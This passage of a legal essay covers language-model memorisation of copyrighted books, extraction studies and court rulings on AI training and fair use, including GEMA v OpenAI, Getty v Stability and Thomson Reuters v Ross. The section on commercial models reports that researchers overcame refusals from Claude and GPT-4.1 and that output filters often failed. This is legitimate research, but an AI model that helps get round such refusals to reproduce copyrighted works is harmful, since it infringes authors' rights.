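| 0.50 | about 0.00000000000009% | 1.1 quadrillion |

Fifty tokens are only about 37 words. A model that gave each correct token a 50 per cent chance would be predicting very well, since it has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, but it would almost never reproduce the whole passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a probability of at least 0.1 per cent of reproducing the passage as evidence of memorisation. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

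They checked this threshold on novels published after the models' training ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of 1 per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. This is good evidence that the test does not count fluent guessing as memorisation.

Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing a long one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. The model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on, but the same test would flag 1.84 per cent of passages it had never seen. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.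 With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

Tests that require an exact match instead undercount memorisation, because they miss copies in which a word or a comma has changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing a few tokens to differ raised the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for the same model.

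### Whole books in open-weight models

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. They used 200 books from Books3, the pirate collection that Anthropic and MosaicML also used. They started a new test every ten characters and measured how much of each book fell within at least one passage that a model could reproduce.

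Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The results for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training, show how widely the share varies. The last three columns give the percentage of each book that lies in passages with at least the stated probability.

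| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

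How much of a book a model memorises depends on the model's size and on choices made in training. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4 and 6 per cent. The developers had trained all three on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine whether a model memorises it. The newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of the same size.

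A passage-by-passage test requires the tester to supply half of the text, so it does not show that anyone could obtain a readable book. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, but the result refutes the claim that a model never holds more than general patterns of language.

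Experiments from July 2026 show that a model can memorise much more of a book than a user is likely to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of several books with a later one by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything new in the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. A court's answer could therefore depend heavily on whether it asked what the model contained or what a user could get out of it.

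### Books from commercial models

Companies that offer a model only through their own service can train it to refuse requests and can filter its output. To see how much text still came out, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that closely matched the book and appeared in the right order. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

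| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the book, but the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings also differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but in further experiments it reproduced text from later chapters.

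*Harry Potter* was again an exception. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, but most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. Grok reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, and GPT-4.1 reproduced none of it. All four models failed the initial test for Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War* and for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers had included as a control. But a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3 per cent came to about 3,700 words, far more than the about 300 that *The Nation* took from Gerald Ford's memoirs.

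*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports much higher figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after the researchers trained them further. They tested 81 books and recovered up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book by their measure. Cooper objects that this measure counts matches as short as five words and pools them from 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could arrive at an author's wording by rearranging words from the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported share was between 20 and 51 per cent, although no single output matched more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt.

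Cooper co-wrote the competing studies, but the criticism is convincing, especially since the criticised paper included no test on books that the models had never seen. The longest recovered passage, about 460 words, is real evidence of memorisation, but the 85 to 90 per cent figure does not show that anyone could read most of a book this way. The difference matters beyond research because plaintiffs have asked Cooper about citing the paper in copyright suits.

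### Whether the model is itself a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model that can reproduce a novel must in some sense contain it. The paper, as quoted by Cooper and colleagues, says that a model is not "a magical portal" to some other source of text, so whatever it reproduces must be encoded in its parameters. Nobody can point to the parameters that hold a given sentence, but a model can still be a copy, just as a piano roll is a copy even though people can't read it.

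The comparison between a model and a piano roll works well for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, because the model produces the book from a few words. A piano roll plays its tune every time, so the comparison works less well for a passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear in a model's output. Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument is therefore strongest when a model reproduces a work reliably, and a court could reasonably treat the same model as a copy of one book but not of another.

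If a court found that a model is a copy, developers who publish their models' parameters would face serious consequences. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, Meta might have distributed a million copies of *Harry Potter*. A court could award damages for each infringed work and order the model destroyed. American judges have so far been unreceptive to the argument that models are themselves infringing works.

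Even if a model is a copy, it can still be fair use. If it stays on the developer's servers and produces only non-infringing text, the copy inside it resembles the working copies in *Sega*, which customers never received. That comparison is weaker when the developer gives the model itself to the public. The result would be odd as a matter of policy, since it would penalise companies for sharing their models, and Cooper and colleagues see no good reason for copyright to do so. (One of them, Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.)

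### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model is a copy, and reached opposite results. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA alleged that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts.

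The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that both OpenAI's model and its output infringed copyright, as TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains. The probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If each token had a probability of 99 per cent, the model would reproduce a 50-token verse more often than not.

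OpenAI argued that the German exception for text and data mining covered memorisation. The court disagreed, because a lasting copy of a lyric inside a model does not serve the analysis that the exception permits. It also rejected a defence based on incidental inclusion in other material, holding that the other material must itself be a work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, points out that the EU directive says "other material", not "other work", and suggests that rare and unintended memorisation could qualify. That is a reasonable reading, but it is harder to call a lyric incidental when a simple request produces it.

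The London case began with a much broader complaint. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports in the Press Gazette that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing infringing copies into the country and distributing them there. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued the model was such a copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed Getty's copyright.

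Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November. She accepted that an "article" under the British statute can be intangible, so a downloaded model could qualify, but held that it must be or contain a copy of the work. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion's parameters "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The copying during training did not make the finished model an infringing copy.

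These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics on request, while Getty, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, seems to have been unable to show nearly identical output. Getty instead argued that a model is an infringing copy "as soon as it is made", whatever it can reproduce. A judge could reject that argument and still find that another model contained a particular photograph. The rulings do conflict over Smith's broader statement that the parameters are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training. The tests on *Harry Potter* show that such patterns can be specific enough to reproduce a book, so it is safer to read her statement as a finding about Getty's evidence than as a description of every model.

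Neither ruling was final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, notes that the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Later that month, Getty received permission to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the term does not require an actual copy, so it could win its appeal without showing that Stable Diffusion stores any of its pictures.

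### Uneven memorisation, duplicates and filters

Defenders of training can fairly say that most models memorise little of most books. This is a good answer to the claim that a language model is a compressed library, but it does not help a developer against an author whose work a model has largely memorised, such as J. K. Rowling. The tests also give only a minimum for memorisation, because longer prompts can extract more text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 per cent when given 800. The variation between models and books may help developers more on procedure. Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes memorisation claims unsuitable for class actions, because each author would need separate evidence about each model and book.

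Developers can also remove duplicates from the training data, since a model is more likely to memorise text it has seen many times. Sag notes that this usually means keeping a copy of the data, which itself needs a legal justification. Removing duplicates also works better for whole documents than for quotations, because many articles can quote the same speech without being duplicates of one another. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce famous lines quoted in one such book, including a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

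Sag has argued that characters are harder still to exclude, using the example of Snoopy, the cartoon beagle. The training data may contain thousands of different pictures of Snoopy, from which a model can learn what he looks like much as it learns what a cat looks like. Because the pictures differ, deleting duplicates leaves most of them in place. But copyright protects Snoopy as a character, unlike the general appearance of a cat, and a new picture of him can infringe without copying any one drawing.

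The same difficulty arises with novels, and tests for matching text don't detect it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered no long passage of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but the model wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a character from the book's opening, fights the Others in the snow. They noticed similar borrowing of names, plots and themes in the output of all four models, though they did not measure it. Judge Stein thought a jury could find that ChatGPT's versions of Martin's stories infringed copyright, and some of this text might infringe for the same reason.

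Filters protect more directly, because they can block a passage even when the model has memorised it. A filter that compares output with known books should catch long quotations, but it would miss Ser Waymar unless it also recognised characters. In the tests on commercial models, filters and refusals often failed to stop even long quotations, and the researchers sometimes sent hundreds of requests before one was blocked or refused. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter. A filter also doesn't remove the copy that the Munich court found inside the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement.

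If filters cannot be perfect, responsibility may depend on how much effort a user needed to extract the text. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text than when someone runs thousands of prompts to obtain it. On that view, the case is stronger against the developers of Gemini and Grok, which reproduced text readily, than against the developer of Claude, even though Claude reproduced more of *Harry Potter*.

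Google Books won in court even though it showed readers some of the text, so defenders can cite it too. But Google limited in advance how much any search could reveal, and Judge Leval said that a long continuous passage would raise a different question. Gemini produced 9,070 words of *Harry Potter* in one nearly unbroken passage. Google also kept its scans on secure computers, whereas anyone with access to a model can try to extract a book from it. Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people will bother, since there are easier ways to pirate a book, and the nearly complete copy from Claude cost about $120.

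## Market harm: substitution, dilution and lost licences

Most models retain little of most books, so few authors can complain that a model reproduces theirs. Many still say they lose money, because AI-written books compete with their own or because developers paid nothing for the copies. Judges disagree about which of these losses count under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work.

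### Three ways a novelist could lose money

Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year, and a developer trains a language model on all her novels without asking her.

A novelist would suffer market substitution if people used a generative model in place of her books. For example, a reader might get it to reproduce her latest novel or write a version with the same plot and characters. Courts have always counted this as market harm, because her own expression reaches the reader and costs her a sale.

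Market dilution is the loss of sales an author suffers when many new works of the same kind crowd the market, even though none of them copies hers. If people used a model trained on a romance novelist's books to write thousands of romances, and these took a tenth of all romance sales, she might sell 9,000 books instead of 10,000. This could happen even if the people who bought the new romances had never read her work.

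She might also lose the licence fee that the developer would have paid to train on her novels. She could lose it even if nobody asked the model for a romance.

An index of a novelist's books would probably not cost her any income. Readers cannot use an index or a table of word frequencies as a substitute for a novel, and neither can generate a competing one. The Second Circuit held in the HathiTrust case that authors cannot claim a fee for a search index that does not replace their books. An index might also increase a novelist's sales by leading readers to her books.

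A reference tool can replace a work it copies if people use that work to look things up. The *Harry Potter Lexicon*, for example, could replace Rowling's two companion books, though not her novels. Legal publishers' summaries of court opinions are a clearer example, because lawyers use them to find the opinions.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers pay to search for court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each headnote to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain English and receive relevant passages from about ten million opinions. Its tool generated no text. The District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023) recounts that Ross first tried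 to get a licence to use Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters does not let anyone use Westlaw to develop a competitor.

Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. For example, a headnote stating that a seller must disclose a known defect might become the question "Must a seller disclose a known defect?" The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The tool learned from these examples which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

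Judge Stephanos Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found that the question resembled the headnote so closely, and the opinion so little, that no reasonable juror could doubt that LegalEase had copied the headnote. He had left fair use to a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross had not produced enough evidence to show either that its product was no substitute for Westlaw or that training data had no potential market.

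In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticised Bibas for treating the fourth factor as the most important, which the Supreme Court no longer does. But Sag allowed that the finding of market harm might be reasonable in this case, since Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer argued that copyright "is not about protecting markets". Thomson Reuters said that it had lost subscribers and potential revenue from licensing training data, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability in Ross*. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Thomson Reuters argued there was a market for such data because Ross had paid a third party after failing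 to get a licence, and that Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. The claim about subscribers is stronger, because Thomson Reuters could lose customers to Ross, but it is hard to see how it lost a licence fee that it was unwilling to accept.

The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, in the first decision on AI training by an American appeals court. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original because the editors had to choose which points of law to summarise and how to word them.

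On the first factor, Ross stressed that no user saw a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find the law, so she considered the use minimally transformative at best.

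Ross relied on the Google Books decision and on the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court distinguished them. Google's search served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead people to buy one, whereas Ross hoped that lawyers would stop using Westlaw. On the software cases, the court held that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The software companies had needed to copy code to reach its functional elements, but Ross used the headnotes because that was easier than having its questions written from the ten million free opinions.

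The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross argued that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That would be about 22,000, so the figure must include many besides the 2,243 in the ruling.) The court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. It had advertised its service as an alternative at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. By the time of the ruling, Ross no longer threatened the market. It had closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes.

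The decision matters for generative AI, but it is also a setback for the broader argument about computational analysis. Ross's tool was a kind of search engine that showed its users only public documents, never the headnotes. This was a non-expressive use under the version of Sag's principle based on what reaches the audience, yet Ross still lost. So non-expressive use is not enough to establish fair use, at least in the Third Circuit.

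The substitution was also unusual because a lawyer who switched to Ross did not receive Westlaw's headnotes from it, just as someone who bought Connectix's PlayStation emulator received none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit treated Sony's lost sales as the result of legitimate competition. The two rulings are consistent only if they turn on whether the copying was necessary. That test would still protect a word counter, which has to copy the text, but not Ross, which had another way to write its questions.

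The Third Circuit has also ruled for UpCodes, a business that publishes complete technical standards that governments have incorporated into law. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the court held that UpCodes's fair use defence would probably succeed, after the trial judge had found the evidence of market harm equivocal at best. UpCodes published the standards so that people could read the law, whereas the organisation that wrote them intended them for technical use. Ross and Westlaw, by contrast, had much the same purpose, which mattered more to the court than whether anyone read the copies.

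The Copyright Alliance and the Authors Alliance read the Ross decision very differently. Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that generally favours broad fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, because there are few accurate ways to state a narrow point of law in a sentence or two.

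Madigan's warning is justified in one respect. The court considered the product Ross wanted to build as well as the training, so a developer in the Third Circuit can't rely only on the fact that nobody reads its training copies. But most developers of general models don't aim to replace a particular publisher, and the purpose of a model that writes code and answers medical questions differs more from a novel's than Ross's purpose did from Westlaw's. The court emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

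### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Ross's tool did not write headnotes, so it could not have diluted the market for them. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity still alleged dilution, along with substitution and lost licences, in a brief against Ross. The dilution theory fits generative models much better, and it received its fullest judicial support fifteen months before the Third Circuit ruled.

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use. But he also wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

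Like Judge Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Chhabria found the training "highly transformative", but he thought that market harm could outweigh this. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed that it would produce no more than about 50 words from any of them. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' results for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The authors also claimed licence fees for training, which Chhabria rejected as circular.

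He thought they should have argued dilution. A language model can produce "literally millions of secondary works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the books it was trained on. He expected the effect to vary by type of work, and thought AI could substantially damage the markets for romance and spy novels, for example. He suggested that people would probably go on buying Agatha Christie, but that AI-written books might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He predicted that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the case overall.

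The thirteen authors lost because they had done almost nothing to prove dilution. According to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta*, they never mentioned it in their complaint, had no expert analysis of lost sales, and relied mainly on press reports of AI novels flooding Amazon. Meta produced data showing that the release of its model had not affected sales of the authors' books. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but once it had offered some evidence, the authors needed evidence of their own to get a trial. Judge Robinson had been more willing to assume harm in the Internet Archive case, where she thought it obvious that free copies of a book would replace paid ones, but it is less obvious that a free machine-written romance would replace a particular novelist's book.

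According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs would have to show that the defendant's model can write complete works in the same genre, that those works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiff's. They would also have to show that the model competes so well because of copyrighted writing rather than older books that anyone may copy.

That last requirement could greatly reduce the claim. Suppose that AI-written romances have reduced the novelist's sales from 10,000 to 9,000. If a model trained only on licensed and public domain books would have reduced them to 9,200, the unlicensed copying accounts for 200 lost sales, not 1,000. Her own novels were a tiny part of the training data, so leaving them out would have saved hardly any of the 200. A dilution claim therefore makes sense only if a court considers the effect of copying many authors' books together.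 The fourth factor allows for this, since courts applying it consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread.

### Whether copyright protects authors from dilution

The Copyright Office had already endorsed the idea in its May 2025 report on AI training, while acknowledging that this was "uncharted territory". It argued that the statute refers to any effect on the potential market, not only to the sale of copies. Its example was also romance fiction. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romances went on sale, people would probably buy fewer of the human-written ones in the training data and have more trouble finding them.

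Edward Lee, the law professor who defends training as research into new technology, objects that this would extend copyright to competition from works that copy none of an author's expression. The Justice Department and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make much the same argument in their briefs. Under *Campbell*, the relevant harm is substitution, and one romance novelist does not infringe another's copyright by taking some of her readers.

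One answer is that the novelist would be suing the developer, not the people who sell the AI-written romances. Her claim would be that the developer copied her books, which copyright plainly covers, and dilution would only help decide whether that copying was excused. This is a good reply to the charge that dilution gives her a monopoly over romances. But it does not explain *Connectix*, where the court was also deciding whether to excuse copying and still disregarded Sony's lost sales.

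Chhabria relied on the scale of the threat, calling Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt" because a model lets one person produce an enormous number of books. But the harm might be large without being a kind that copyright exists to prevent. A better reason to distinguish *Connectix* is that the engineers in that case wanted functional elements, which copyright does not protect. A developer that copies romances to make a model better at writing romances wants, at least partly, what the novelists contributed. This argument depends on the developer's purpose, so it would apply more strongly to a company selling a romance-writing tool than to one whose customers mostly write emails and software.

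### When a licence fee counts as lost

Claims for lost licence fees run into the circularity Leval warned about. The novelist has lost a fee only if the developer owed her one, so she can't use the missing fee to prove that the copying was unfair.

The Second Circuit tried to deal with this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the case about scientists who photocopied journal articles. The publishers had little evidence that the photocopying cost them subscriptions. But the Copyright Clearance Center already sold companies licences to photocopy, and Texaco could have bought one. The court held that lost fees count only if they come from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets, and that photocopying licences met this test. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who later wrote the *TVEyes* opinion, dissented, arguing that a market for these licences would develop only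 if courts first rejected the fair use defence.

Jacobs was right that the test is still partly circular. If companies buy licences because they fear lawsuits, their payments show only that the law is uncertain. But the test does exclude fees that an owner has only imagined, and the photocopies in *Texaco* served the same purpose as the publishers' own copies.

In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court used the purpose of the copying to limit which lost fees count. An illustrated history of the Grateful Dead had reproduced concert posters at a small size after its publisher and the posters' owner failed to agree on a fee. The court held that the use was transformative, and that an owner cannot count the loss of fees for a transformative use as market harm. The court avoided the circularity by deciding the first factor, the purpose of the use, before considering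 the fee.

Judges in AI cases have divided along these lines. Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative and gave no weight to lost training fees, while Bibas found Ross's use not transformative and counted even a potential market for training data. If Judge Stein finds that OpenAI's training was transformative, the authors in New York will struggle to rely on the fees they might have charged, however many licences other companies have bought.

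### What the licensing deals show

AI companies have bought many licences. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement with News Corp that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. That year HarperCollins offered the authors of some of its older non-fiction books $2,500 per title to let an AI company train on the books for three years, with the publisher receiving the same amount. The offer did not include romances, but at that rate a novelist with ten books would receive $25,000.

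The deals undermine the argument that licensing is impossible, at least for large publishers. The Copyright Office gave them considerable weight, and said that where licences are available or likely to become available, the loss of those licences counts against fair use. But a developer would still need licences from a vast number of small authors and website owners, many of whom would be hard to identify, and an agreement with HarperCollins does not show that this would be practical.

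AI companies also pay for more than permission to copy. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp lets it display the publisher's journalism in answers, which is a different use from training. Reddit has agreements with OpenAI and Google reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year. According to Mass Law Blog, Reddit's licensees receive structured data and immediate notice when users delete posts. Since Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, the payments can't simply be for a copyright licence, but they do show that AI companies will pay for well-organised human writing.

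A developer may also pay to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win, which is why *Campbell* did not hold a request for permission against 2 Live Crew. If courts treated payment as an admission, companies would have a reason to refuse to pay until a judge ordered them to.

### Whether readers would choose the machine's version

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) provide experimental evidence that AI writing could replace human writing. They asked writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. 159 readers, some trained writers themselves, compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which were by AI.

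When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers further trained a version of ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred the AI writing. These odds ratios show the trained readers' preferences, with figures above 1 favouring the AI and those below 1 favouring the human.

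| How the AI wrote the excerpt | Faithfulness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| After further training on the author's works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

The further training and writing cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimated was 99.7 per cent less than a professional writer would typically charge. The figure excludes the work of turning short passages into a publishable book.

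The experiment is good evidence for a novelist who objects to a model trained specifically on her books. It is weaker evidence against the developer of a general model, because the trained readers disliked what the general models wrote, though newer models may do better without extra training. Readers also judged anonymous passages of a page or two, whereas people who buy novels want a story that holds together for 300 pages and often choose an author they already know. Nobody could calculate from these preferences how many sales the romance novelist would lose.

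Meta's evidence in *Kadrey* had the opposite limitation. It covered real sales, but only of the thirteen authors' books, and only after the release of one company's model. It could not show what would happen to romance novels in general as AI-written books became more common. In September 2023 Amazon limited people who publish through its Kindle service to three new books a day, which suggests that some were uploading books faster than anyone could write them. The limit does not show whether readers bought those books. The authors in the New York litigation will need better evidence to prove dilution.

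### Answers that replace visits

There is better evidence that AI services reduce visits to websites. Google shows an AI-written summary above the results of many searches. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed 900 American adults' browsing from March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches that produced a summary, compared with 15 per cent of those that didn't. They clicked on a link in the summary in only 1 per cent of searches that produced one.

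Some of this difference may be due to the questions. Google is more likely to produce a summary when someone asks a full question, and people might click less often after such questions anyway. But it is plausible that summaries reduce clicks, since a person who has read the answer has less reason to open the page it came from. Judge Nelson expected Arriba's thumbnails to have the opposite effect.

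A model can also replace a source without retrieving anything from it. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity on the site fell by 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. ChatGPT could not search the web for most of that period, so its answers came mainly from what it had learned in training.

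Copyright does not recognise every loss of visitors as a harm, because it does not protect facts. A model is free to tell a programmer which command sorts a list, just as Google's snippets were free to show the year Roosevelt caught polio. A website funded by advertising may lose more from millions of such answers than a novelist loses from a pirated book, and still have no copyright claim.

The site has a much better claim, like the Associated Press's against Meltwater, if the service copies or closely paraphrases its articles. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss similar claims against Cohere, an AI company. News publishers had alleged that Cohere's summaries followed the structure and wording of their articles closely enough to replace them. The Copyright Office also considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when the service summarises articles instead of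 linking to them.

This form of substitution threatens some writers much more than others. Someone who asks for the plot of a romance usually still has to read the book to enjoy it, but someone who asks for the result of last night's election no longer needs the newspaper. A newspaper can therefore have a strong claim against a company over its answer service even if its claim over training would be weak, and a novelist may well be in the opposite position.

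## Laws outside the United States that permit computational analysis

An American company that copies books for computer analysis usually learns whether its copying was fair use only after someone sues. Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union have tried to settle the question in advance by writing exceptions into their copyright law. These exceptions all distinguish analysing a work from reading it, but they differ on whether companies can use them and whether an author can refuse.

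### Japan: use without enjoyment

Japanese law defines a work as a creative expression of "thoughts or sentiments". Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the legislature adopted in 2018, anyone may use a work to the extent necessary if they don't aim to enjoy those thoughts or sentiments, or to let anyone else enjoy them. The article's examples include data analysis, such as comparing or classifying the words or images in a large number of works, and computer processing in which nobody perceives the work's expression.

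The Japanese rule is very close to Sag's principle. It also shares his exception for software, because its example about computer processing does not cover running a program. But the Japanese test concerns the copier's purpose, not whether a person sees the copy, so Accolade's engineers would probably pass it even though they read Sega's code.

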